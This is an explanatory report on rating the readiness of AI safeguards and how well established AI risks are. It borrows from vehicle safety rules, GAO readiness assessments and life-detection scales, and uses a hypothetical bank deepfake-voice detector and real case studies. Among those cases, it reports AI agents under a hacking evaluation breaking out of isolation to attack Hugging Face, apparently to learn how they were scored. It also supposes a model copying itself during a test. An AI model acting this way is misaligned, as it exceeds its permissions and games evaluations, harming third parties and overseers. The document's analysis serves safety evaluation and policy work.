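The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its first statistical evaluation of electronic stability control (ESC) in 2004. In September 2006, its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2006) proposed requiring ESC in cars and other vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA estimated from its crash studies that ESC would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for passenger cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles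 (SUVs). According to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, ESC could also prevent 71 percent of the car rollovers and 84 percent of the SUV rollovers that would otherwise occur in such crashes.

People who bought ESC early may have been more careful drivers, which would exaggerate the system's measured benefit. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing the same model before and after the manufacturer fitted ESC, and by using crashes that it shouldn't affect as a baseline. Suppose the older version of a car has 100 single-vehicle crashes for every 100 times another driver hits it from behind while it is standing still. If the newer version has 66 for every 100, its single-vehicle crashes have fallen by 34 percent relative to the baseline. The comparison does not depend on how many of each version are on the road or how far people drive them. It is still weaker than a randomised trial,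 because the newer version may have other improvements, such as better tyres.

NHTSA issued the final rule requiring ESC on 6 April 2007. According to NHTSA, manufacturers phased the system in over model years 2009 to 2011, and it has been mandatory on every new vehicle the rule covers since model year 2012. The full requirement took effect eight years after the first evaluation and about 17 years after the first sale. NHTSA predicted that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it, which takes many years because old cars stay in use. NHTSA's continued statistical evaluations, the latest from 2011, showed that ESC had significantly reduced fatal rollovers.

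In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers*, Claybrook (2007), then president of the consumer group Public Citizen, welcomed the faster timetable but complained that the required systems were less advanced than those already on sale. Claybrook feared that manufacturers would stop selling the better ones. A mandate can make a countermeasure universal and still set the standard too low.

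The case for requiring ESC by law was unusually strong because the benefit was large and had been seen in real crashes, and several manufacturers had already shown they could build the system. On the six-stage ladder, ESC had reached early adoption and was starting to scale before legislation led to mainstream use.

### The hype cycle measures attention

Gartner, a US research and advisory company, has published hype cycles since 1995. These charts plot expectations of a technology against time. Expectations rise sharply after a trigger, reach a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover slowly and level off as the technology becomes productive. Gartner's analysts place each technology on this curve.

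The chart is popular and easy to grasp, but a technology does not have to pass any test to move along it. The evidence for the curve is also weak. In 2016 two innovation researchers, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert, looked for it in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies. The shape can also mislead people, because it suggests that a disappointing technology will normally recover. Most drugs that disappoint never recover, and neither did SIKE. Gartner can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before it reaches the plateau, but the curve still shows a recovery.

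Attention is worth tracking at the policy debate stage, but a trough of disillusionment may simply be a sensible response to bad results.

### What carries over to AI

Control groups carry over to AI fairly easily. A company can switch a safeguard on for a random share of its traffic and compare the results, provided that the harm is common enough to count and that leaving the other users unprotected for a while is acceptable. The energy scales are useful too, because a safeguard that works may still be too expensive for small companies or need staff they don't have. But solar farms have customers who want electricity, whereas a company that installs an AI safeguard often pays for it and other people get most of the benefit. Demand for safeguards may therefore never appear without a law or pressure from insurers.

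Open attack is harder to copy for AI safeguards. NIST could publish every design in full because a good cryptographic method stays secure even when attackers know everything except the key. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has no equivalent of the key, so publishing its details may show attackers how to get around it. Companies can still invite outsiders to attack a running system and pay those who succeed, but a system is harder to break for people who can't see inside it, so their failures are weaker evidence that it is secure.

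The target of the tests also has to stay the same from one stage to the next. Human biology doesn't change between phase I and phase III trials, and neither does the physics of skidding from year to year. The method underlying SIKE also stayed the same, although knowledge about it changed. An AI safeguard, by contrast, protects a model that its developer keeps replacing, often within months, and each replacement may make some earlier test results irrelevant.

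This makes slow methods much less useful. NIST took nearly eight years to get from its call to the first standards, and NHTSA took eight to get from its first evaluation to full coverage of new vehicles. If a study of one AI filter took that long, it would end years after the model the filter was meant to protect had been replaced. Longer studies are more useful for countermeasures that change little between models, such as a duty to report incidents.

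Finally, each of these fields except energy had an outcome that was hard to dispute, such as whether a patient survived, a car crashed or somebody recovered the key. Some AI harms are like this, including money lost to fraud. Others depend on judgement, such as whether a chatbot's answer gave a would-be weapon-maker meaningful help. A catastrophe that has never happened has no measured rate, so no equivalent of the crash studies can show that a countermeasure reduces it. Evaluators have to use a substitute, such as the share of dangerous test questions that a model refuses to answer. Drug researchers also use substitutes when they measure a chemical in the blood instead of waiting to see who recovers. Both groups have to show that the substitute tracks the outcome people care about, but AI evaluators have far fewer cases to check against.

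## How to carry out a readiness assessment

GAO's 2020 guide to readiness assessment, for which it consulted more than 180 experts, divides the work into five steps: planning the review and choosing a team, identifying the critical elements, assessing them, reporting the findings, and using them. GAO wrote the guide for large government projects such as submarines and nuclear waste plants, so the steps need some changes for AI countermeasures.

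In a hypothetical case, criminals have started phoning a bank with cloned voices, which software generates from recordings of real customers, and asking for money transfers. The bank is testing a detector that flags callers whose voices seem synthetic. The bank's managers want to know whether they can drop the usual security questions for callers the detector clears.

### Step 1: plan the review and choose the team

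The project manager drafts a plan, and the assessors check it before they start. The plan states the purpose and scope of the review, the definitions of the levels, what will count as evidence and how the assessors will handle disagreement. Developers can assess their own work informally to track progress. When the assessment will inform a decision to commit a lot of money, GAO recommends using three to five experts from outside the project who have signed statements of independence. Project staff can observe. If there are too few independent experts, a separate board can review the assessors' work. This may often be necessary for AI safeguards, because many of the people who know a frontier model best work for its developer.

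For an AI countermeasure, the plan should begin with the threat model and the operational environment, because the rating depends on them. The detector might rate highly against a teenager with a free app but poorly against an intelligence service that can practise on its own copy of the detector. The bank's plan names organised criminals who use commercial cloning software, have a few minutes of a customer's speech from social media and can call as often as they like. The environment is live phone calls, with compressed sound, background noise and customers with colds.

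The plan should also state the range of tasks the rating covers. *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, argues that a readiness level for AI means little without a level of generality. It plots the two against each other, and the same technology typically gets a lower readiness level as the range of tasks widens. A detector that has worked on English calls to one bank may be ready for that job, while detecting any cloned voice is still at the research stage. If the vendor claims that the detector can catch any cloned voice, assessors should rate it for that wider task.

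### Step 2: identify the critical elements

A critical element is a part that the countermeasure needs in order to work and whose maturity is in doubt. To find these elements, assessors list every part of the system and ask GAO's two sets of questions about each one. The first set covers novelty, including whether the part is new, modified or used in an unfamiliar setting. The second covers consequences, such as whether a poor understanding of the part could affect performance or cost. A part is a candidate if at least one answer in each set is "yes".

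The bank's assessors settle on four:

- the model that tells real voices from cloned ones
- the link that feeds it sound from the phone system
- the vendor's process for updating it when new cloning software appears
- the staff who deal with flagged calls

The phone link is old technology, but the model was trained on clean studio recordings, so using the two together is new. The customer database is also essential, but it is old and its use has not changed, so the assessors leave it off the list and write down why.

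Assessors can easily overlook critical technologies that they know well. GAO found that the US Army had failed to identify all the critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system, partly because it had long experience with some of them. The Navy's 2015 assessment of its Columbia-class submarines also left out several, so Congress may not have known all the risks in a $126 billion programme. Listing too many critical technologies draws money and attention away from those that need the most work.

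The critical elements of a law or company practice may be people and powers. For example, a duty to report AI incidents may fail if the regulator has nobody who can interpret the reports. GAO's method can accommodate this because it covers processes as well as hardware and software. The US defence department also considers whether an organisation has a workforce with the necessary skills.

### Step 3: assess the evidence

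The assessors first agree with the project's manager on what evidence each level requires. They then read the test reports, interview the people who ran the tests, and check that the test conditions and the version tested were suitable. If there isn't enough evidence, they ask for more. If the tests were too unrealistic to support any conclusion, the assessors can decline to give a level.

GAO counts the adversary and the methods of attack as part of the test environment for information technology. An AI safeguard therefore needs enough tests in which people actively try to beat it. If the detector catches all 300 cloned calls in a test, as many as about 1 percent of such calls could still fool it, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a gang that made 2,000 calls would get through about 20 times. The estimate applies only to clones like those in the test.

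*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's scale to software that learns from data. Its ten levels run from 0, for first principles, to 9, for deployment, and a project has to pass a review to leave each level. The head of the research team can review the work alone at level 0, engineers from outside the team join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Level 4 requires real data from the intended use, and level 6 adds tests with inputs designed to mislead the model.

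A summary card stays with the project from level to level, so that people who join late can see what earlier teams assumed. One example describes software, at level 4 at the time, that helps pathologists examine brain tissue. According to the card, the software is more than 97 percent accurate on the five main brain cancers, but the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a human expert must stay involved. A card for the voice detector would list the phone networks and languages in its training data.

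The framework's switchbacks, or planned returns to earlier levels, continue after deployment. If a team changes any component of a deployed system, the system goes back to level 7 or lower. At level 7, engineers test how the parts work together, so if the vendor retrains the detector every month, the bank has to repeat those tests every month. This is expensive, but necessary because a retrained model can get worse at something it used to do well.

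Lavin and colleagues rate a whole system at the level of its least mature part, and GAO uses the same rule for groups of related technologies. A detection model at level 8 does not help much if the procedure for handling flagged calls is a draft at level 3. Lavin and colleagues call their framework "proven", but their evidence is mainly accounts of projects that used it, which can't show how those projects would have gone without it.

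### A profile instead of an average

A level for each part still leaves out questions that concern the countermeasure as a whole, such as whether it is legal. van der Lee, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential of EU-funded security research*, start from a practical problem. Public authorities and companies take up fewer results of EU-funded security research than the EU had hoped, and a technology readiness level doesn't explain why. Their project, MultiRATE, therefore proposes seven separate scales:

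- technology
- society
- security
- law, privacy and ethics
- integration with other systems
- commercialisation
- manufacturing

The proposal is conceptual and includes no test results. Two of its four peer reviewers approved it and two had reservations. But the idea of a readiness profile is sound, and the same system can score very differently on different scales. *RAIL* cites case studies in which commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on a scale that also sets minimum standards for matters such as governance and data.

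The bank uses five of the seven scales. It leaves out manufacturing because software is easy to copy, and commercialisation because the detector is already on sale. It requires level 7 before it will drop the security questions. All the scores here are invented.

| Dimension | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The finished product passed tests on phone calls with ordinary cloned voices | 8 |
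| Integration | It has run inside the call-centre software for a year without trouble | 9 |
| Law, privacy and ethics | Lawyers have approved the final version and the notice to customers | 8 |
| Society | Customers in a trial on live calls accepted it, with few complaints | 7 |
| Security | A few laboratory trials used clones altered to fool the detector | 3 |

The bank would drop the questions if it went by the average, which is exactly 7, but keep them if it went by the minimum, which is 3. The minimum is the better guide because, without the questions, criminals who learn to disguise their clones would face no other check, even after a year of smooth running in the call centre.

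Averaging also fails for a mathematical reason. Levels are ranks, so level 6 is above level 5, but the distance between them isn't fixed. GAO points out that moving from level 3 to 4 may take a different amount of effort from moving from 6 to 7. Suppose safeguard A scores 3 and 7 on two dimensions, and safeguard B scores 5 and 6. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If someone renumbers level 7 as 10 because it is much harder to reach, without changing the order of the levels, A's average rises to 6.5 and overtakes B's, even though the evidence is the same. B has the higher minimum under either numbering.

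The minimum score also has weaknesses. Using it means treating level 3 for security as equal in seriousness to level 3 for law, which is a judgement. A countermeasure with one weak score can also get the same result as one that is weak in every area, although the first may be months from use and the second years. Decision-makers should therefore see the whole profile and use the minimum to decide whether the countermeasure passes the gate.

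### Rating by software

Some US agencies use calculators that turn answers to standard questions into a readiness level. Supporters say this makes ratings repeatable, while critics worry that assessors will tick boxes instead of thinking. The classifier in *RAIL* automates more of the work by assigning one of nine levels from a written description of an AI project.

One AI agent looks for the most realistic conditions in which the project has demonstrably worked. Six others each check for problems in one area:

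- the definition of the task
- access to data
- data quality
- the legality of using the data
- expert knowledge
- the choice and testing of the algorithm

An agent that finds a problem must quote the relevant passage and cap the rating at 6 or 4, depending on how serious the problem is. Ordinary code then takes the lowest figure. A final agent, the "chief expert", can lower the result but not raise it.

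The developers tried this panel on ten graduate theses from one Mexican institute and compared it with a single AI model. When the single model used the adaptation of TRLs by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, it rated six theses at level 7, which means a prototype working in real use. In one of the six, the student had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The panel, using the developers' own scale, rated no thesis above level 5. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the panel found a statement that the categories in the real validation data were unbalanced, and it capped the rating at 4. The single model, using the same scale, missed this statement and gave the thesis a 5.

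These results don't show that the panel is accurate, because there were no expert ratings to compare it with. Low levels are plausible for student theses, but a program that always output "4" would also produce plausible levels. The panel also took about six times as long as the single model.

The panel's treatment of missing information is a bigger concern for safeguards. The panel caps a rating only when the description mentions a problem, so a vendor can protect its rating by leaving the problem out. Human assessors who follow GAO's procedure would ask for the missing evidence. Software like this could help them search long documents, but it should not give the final rating.

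### When raters disagree

Suppose two assessors independently score the detector's security, and one gives it 3 while the other gives it 6. The first counted only the laboratory trials with disguised clones. The second also counted a vendor test with 5,000 cloned calls over real phone lines, which was realistic except that nobody was trying to beat the detector. The assessors can settle the dispute by checking the threat model rather than averaging their scores, since 4.5 isn't a level on the scale and neither of them believes it. The threat model describes criminals who can try repeatedly and learn from their failures. The vendor's test included no such attackers, so it is good evidence for the technology score but weak evidence for the security score, which should be 3.

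Assessors should score separately before they talk, because otherwise the most confident person may sway the rest and hide a disagreement. With enough ratings, they can also measure how well they agree, most simply as the share of cases in which two raters give the same level. In *RAIL*, the panel and the single model gave the same level to eight of the ten theses when they used the same scale, and were one level apart on the other two.

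Agreement of 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because raters who both favour one level will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The single model gave level 5 to eight theses, and the panel gave it to six. If both had assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on level 5 in 48 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.6). Matches at levels 3 and 4 add 4 percentage points, so chance agreement is 52 percent. Observed agreement was 80 percent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which is moderate. With only ten theses, this figure is very uncertain.

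The definitions of the levels can affect a rating more than the choice of rater. When the same AI model rated ten theses on both NASA's original scale and the version adapted for AI, it gave only one thesis the same level on both (kappa was slightly below zero). The other nine all got a higher level on the adapted scale. A gap that always runs in one direction suggests that the raters are applying different standards or, in this case, that the prompts set different standards.

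Two raters can also agree and both be wrong, so it helps to compare their ratings with those of experts in the technology. *RAIL* reports that an earlier AI assistant gave the same rating as experts for four of eight prototypes and was one level off for three more. A one-level error may not matter in a survey of a whole field, but it can determine whether a safeguard passes a gate.

### Steps 4 and 5: report and use the findings

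The report gives the level of each critical element and the evidence for it. GAO wants evidence cited by chapter or page, and does not accept vague mentions of test results. Managers check the facts and reply in writing. If they disagree with a rating, they have to supply evidence, and their objection goes into the report. For an AI countermeasure, the report also needs to include the threat model, the date, and the exact versions of the safeguard and attack tools used in the tests. Details of successful attacks could help criminals, so the bank may have to leave them out of the version it shares widely.

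GAO's experts estimate that a rating stays useful for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. The bank would have good reason to repeat the security tests early if a better cloning program were released.

When a technology is rated low, GAO says managers can switch to a more mature alternative, write a plan for developing the weak part, or revise their budget and schedule. GAO considers it unacceptable to carry on as if a technology known to be immature will mature on time. When the US Navy began developing its P-8A patrol aircraft, none of the four critical technologies was mature, but the programme had identified a mature backup for each.

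Similarly, the bank can keep the security questions, use the detector only to flag calls for a closer look, and hire a red team to test it with disguised voice clones. For large transfers, staff can hang up and call the customer back on the number in the bank's records. If the red team's work later raises the security score to 7, every dimension will meet the bank's requirement.

### Common errors

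Developers who rate their own countermeasure have an incentive to rate it highly, as applicants for EU grants do. GAO mentions anecdotal reports of managers and developers influencing ratings because of budgets and deadlines. Signs of self-rating include an assessment team with no outsiders, a score that exactly matches what the next grant or contract requires, and evidence that consists of plans. Phrases such as "will support" and "is designed to" describe intentions, so assessors should give them no credit.

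Another mistake is to rate the demonstration instead of the product. Suppose the vendor plays the detector 100 real voices and 100 cloned ones. It catches 90 of the clones and wrongly flags one real customer, so 90 of its 91 alarms are correct. But the bank gets 200,000 calls a month, of which perhaps 20 are cloned. At the same error rates, the detector catches 18 clones and flags about 2,000 real customers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct and staff will soon ignore them. The signs of this mistake are test data that are much cleaner or more evenly balanced than real life, or a tested version that is not the one on sale. Lavin and colleagues cite a review of machine-learning models for COVID-19 that found none of them good enough for clinical use, because of flawed methods or bias.

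People also mistake adoption for proof that a countermeasure works. A vendor may say that 40 banks use its detector, which is evidence of demand. The banks may have bought it because a regulator asked what they were doing about cloned voices, or because their competitors had bought it. Even if fraud fell afterwards, the cause may have been lower transfer limits that the banks introduced in the same month. The error is easy to spot because the evidence consists of customer or installation numbers, with no data on losses. To measure the effect, a bank needs a control group, such as a random half of calls for which staff don't see the alarms.

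## Judging how well established a risk is

A readiness assessment rates the countermeasure and assumes the risk is real. That was reasonable for the bank, because criminals with cloned voices were already phoning it, but many AI risks are less certain. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute a lack of stable scientific consensus about the most capable systems to the pace of technical change. People who disagree about how worried to be can still agree on what kind of evidence exists so far, and they can record it on a ladder of evidence.

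### Five rungs of evidence

Like the six stages, this ladder is unofficial. The right-hand column applies it to an invented risk, that AI shopping agents will spend their users' money without permission.

| Rung | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argued possibility | Someone has explained how the harm could happen | An essay describes how an agent might overspend |
| 2. Artificial demonstration | The harm, or a key step towards it, has happened in a set-up designed to produce it | An agent overspends after researchers give it conflicting orders |
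| 3. Realistic test | It has happened in conditions close to real use | An agent overspends during a trial of ordinary shopping |
| 4. Isolated incidents | It has happened outside a test, in documented cases | A shop refunds three customers |
| 5. Measured, recurring harm | Researchers have counted it in a known population | A survey finds that 2 percent of users lose money each year |

A risk moves up when someone finds it in conditions closer to real life. More artificial demonstrations strengthen the evidence for rung 2 but don't move the risk to rung 3. A risk moves down when the evidence for its current rung fails, for example because other researchers can't repeat the result or the test instructions turn out to have hinted at the bad behaviour. The rating can also fall if a control group without AI manages a harmful task as often as people with AI, because the test then hasn't shown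 that AI helps.

The rung doesn't measure how bad or how likely the harm is, so a possible catastrophe on rung 1 may deserve more money than a nuisance on rung 5.

### How astronomers grade claims of alien life

In 1996 NASA scientists announced that a meteorite from Mars seemed to contain microscopic fossils, and President Clinton made a public statement about it. Other scientists later found explanations that did not involve life. To help researchers present such claims more carefully, James Green, NASA's chief scientist at the time, and his colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale in *Nature* in 2021. It has seven levels:

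1. Detect a possible signal.
2. Rule out contamination.
3. Show that life could exist in that environment.
4. Rule out non-biological causes.
5. Find an additional, independent signal.
6. Rule out the remaining alternative explanations.
7. Get independent confirmation.

NASA used the scale in September 2025, when it announced that a rock on Mars contained minerals often linked to microbes on Earth. It placed the finding at the lowest levels, and moving it higher would require analyzing the sample in a laboratory on Earth. The public therefore learned what evidence was still missing along with the news itself.

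AI researchers could announce alarming test results in the same way. Suppose a model copies itself to another computer during a test. A hint in the instructions corresponds to contamination, and an ordinary software fault to a non-biological cause. An independent signal might be the same behaviour in a different model, tested by a different team.

The scale's weaknesses would carry over to AI too. *Life on the Edge* (2025) applies the scale to a disputed report that the atmosphere of Venus contains phosphine, a gas that living things produce on Earth. It warns that lay readers may confuse confidence that the gas is there with the probability that something alive made it. Similarly, a laboratory can be certain that a model misbehaved in a test but have little idea whether it would do so in actual use. Peter Vickers and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that scientists can't rule out explanations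 nobody has thought of yet. Adrian Lenardic and colleagues at Rice University called the scale "inapt and easily abused", because a number does not correct exaggerated language. That is a good reason to publish the reasoning along with the number. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) proposes a protocol for reporting assessments and a framework for making them.

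### AI-made intimate images: rung 5

Sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown are among the best-documented AI harms. Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Australia led a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7 percent said that since they turned 18, someone had made such an image of them, shared one, or threatened to share one. HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026) reports that each of these had happened to about 4 percent.

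Other surveys also find many victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said somebody had generated intimate images of them. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country.

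The two surveys covered different countries, so the difference between 2.2 and about 4 percent does not establish growth. Henry says nobody yet knows how fast the number of victims is increasing, according to UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*, which reports that Google supported the research. The true figures may be higher, since some victims never find out.

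The evidence on who suffers most is harder to interpret. In Henry's survey, 10.2 percent of men reported abuse, compared with 3.8 percent of women. Yet Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and linked 138 women but only nine men to deepfake pornography. Both results could be right, because the survey includes private images and threats, while Shultz's audit covers politicians and what a search engine can find. The effects also differ. HealthDay reports that 42 percent of the female victims feared for their safety, compared with 18 percent of the male victims, and that men were much more likely to say they were "OK with it".

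Definitions matter just as much. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that one in six women in the European Parliament are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They identified 50 affected members, including four men, but found sexual images online of only eight, all women. Many of the others appeared on pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a "nudifier" app, or in search results for images that may have been deleted or may never have existed. These uncertainties affect estimates of the problem's size, but its place on rung 5 is secure because several separate surveys have now measured it.

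### Help for novices in biology: rung 2

Many AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. AI models already beat experts on many written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with the practical side.

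Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from three companies, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

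This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It also surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions from 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* According to Hong and colleagues, the average forecast was that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

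But nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI seriously reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There was also a hint of benefit among participants who attended regularly, where 80 percent of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63 percent of those without. This is weaker evidence than the main result because it was one of several comparisons and excluded people who had dropped out.

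The models have also changed. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. On one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis judged that 56 of them chose correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The AI models had often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, bad advice was part of the barrier, and newer models can remove that part.

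The effect is already clear on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two groups were small, with ten and 47 people, but even the low end of the confidence interval is 2.63. Two earlier experiments at the AI company Anthropic showed the same contrast. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 test of basic laboratory work found no evidence that the company's model Claude helped, while a later test found that people with Claude wrote better hypothetical plans for obtaining a weapon.

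The risk is therefore on rung 2. AI clearly helps with an important step in artificial conditions, but the most realistic test so far did not show that it helps novices complete the whole task. No laboratory trial using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, so the rating is out of date and probably understates the risk.

Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic blocked several scientists whose research with its models could have contributed to biological weapons. These cases suggest that some people with training may be interested in misuse, but they are not evidence about novices, and a blocked request can't show how much the answer would have helped. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. He expects models built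 specially for biology to matter more.

### AI agents acting without permission: rung 4

Researchers have long tested whether AI agents will break rules to complete a task. In July 2026, agents in one such test did so against a company that had no part in it.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents were being evaluated on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

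This moves the risk from rung 3 to rung 4, because the agents entered a real company's systems without its permission. The evidence is unusually good for a single incident, since the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all published accounts. But the agents were in a hacking test, so the incident can't show how often an agent doing office work would exceed its instructions. The 700 agents also count as one incident, because they were communicating with one another. To put the risk on rung 5, researchers would need a count of incidents across many companies and an estimate of how much work agents were doing at the time.

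### How much a clean record proves

If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. This is the rule of three, and it gives a quick way to check the common argument that a risk must be small because nothing has happened yet.

The rule gives the highest rate at which a clean record would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring. If the chance of the event in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. In the bank's test of cloned calls, 300 successful detections were therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent.

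If a company runs an agent through 3,000 tests and it never exceeds its permissions, the true violation rate could still be one in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that would mean 1,000 violations a day.

For a catastrophe, the natural trial is a year, and the public has had access to capable chatbots for only about four years. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula shows that four years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk as high as 53 percent. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk, and it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring it down to 1 percent. Because the clean record provides so little information, any estimate has to rest on other evidence.

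Even that assumes the risk stays the same from year to year and that people would notice an event. AI models improve, so the absence of events in 2024 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026. A failed or secret weapons project might also never become public. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, and argues that this should be stated plainly but should not end the inquiry.

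Finding no cases is much better evidence against common harms than against rare ones. If 7 percent of adults had experienced AI-made image abuse, the chance of finding no victims in a random survey of 100 adults would be less than one in 1,000.

### Comparing the risk with its countermeasure

The grid gives an example of each way in which a risk's rating and its countermeasure's rating can combine.

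| | Countermeasure at an early stage | Countermeasure at a late stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-established risk** | AI-made intimate images, and a duty on payment firms and web hosts to check whom they serve (policy debate) | AI-made intimate images, and a legal duty to remove them within 48 hours (scaling) |
| **Poorly established risk** | An agent starting a weapons project by itself, and agents that recognise and report such dangers (research) | Chatbots helping novices make a pathogen, and rules on ordering synthetic DNA (scaling) |

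The top row lists the same risk twice because its countermeasures differ. Shultz and colleagues report that the United States and Britain now require images to be removed within 48 hours, while the wider duty on suppliers is something they recommend to the EU. The removal rules are more mature, but they apply only once the image exists. Shultz's audit of national parliaments found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes, and Shultz suspects weak enforcement. Countries with a worse problem may also have been quicker to pass laws, so the comparison can't show that the laws have no effect.

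In the bottom right corner, the countermeasure is more mature than the evidence for the risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to deter bioterrorism. Terrorists could misuse synthetic DNA without a chatbot, and a countermeasure that also protects against an older danger like this can be justified before the new one is proven.

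### The cost of waiting and the cost of false alarms

Waiting for a risk to reach rung 5 means waiting until many people have been harmed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes several cases, including the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The disease was officially identified in 1956 and linked to waste water from a chemical factory owned by Chisso. The government did not stop the pollution or ban people from eating the fish. It did not accept that methylmercury was the cause until 1968, when Chisso had stopped using the process that produced it. By September 2011 Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients.

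In 1956 there were already real victims and a likely source, which would put the risk on at least rung 4. Warning people not to eat the fish did not require knowing the exact chemical. Much of the delay came from Chisso obstructing research and the government putting industrial growth first, so better evidence alone might not have been enough.

The agency also looked for false alarms, in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Its researchers examined 88 cases that critics had described this way and confirmed only four: swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. False alarms can still do serious damage, and the American response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths.

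The agency's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Some of the other 84 cases were still unresolved, and some were alarms that had never led to regulation, so they don't all count as correct warnings. The agency also chose most of its case studies because people had ignored a warning, so they can't show how often warnings in general prove right. The review does show that many well-known stories about needless regulation are unsupported when examined closely.

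Some preparations would do far less harm than a mistaken ban if they proved unnecessary, and can start on weaker evidence. Although the risk it will study is still uncertain, Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In the METR article, the trial's co-author argues that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to develop. Companies should also think in advance about which trial results would require switching the safeguards on.

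## The research stage, with chip-based verification as the example

When a countermeasure starts as research, somebody eventually has to decide whether the results justify a trial in real use. The gate out of the research stage has five requirements:

| Requirement | What meets it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A written account of who will attack, with what access and resources | The word "tamper-proof" with no attacker in mind |
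| Working prototype | A version that performs the critical function with all its critical elements connected | A design document, or a demonstration of one part |
| Replication | A separate team builds or runs it and gets similar results | The developers repeat their own test |
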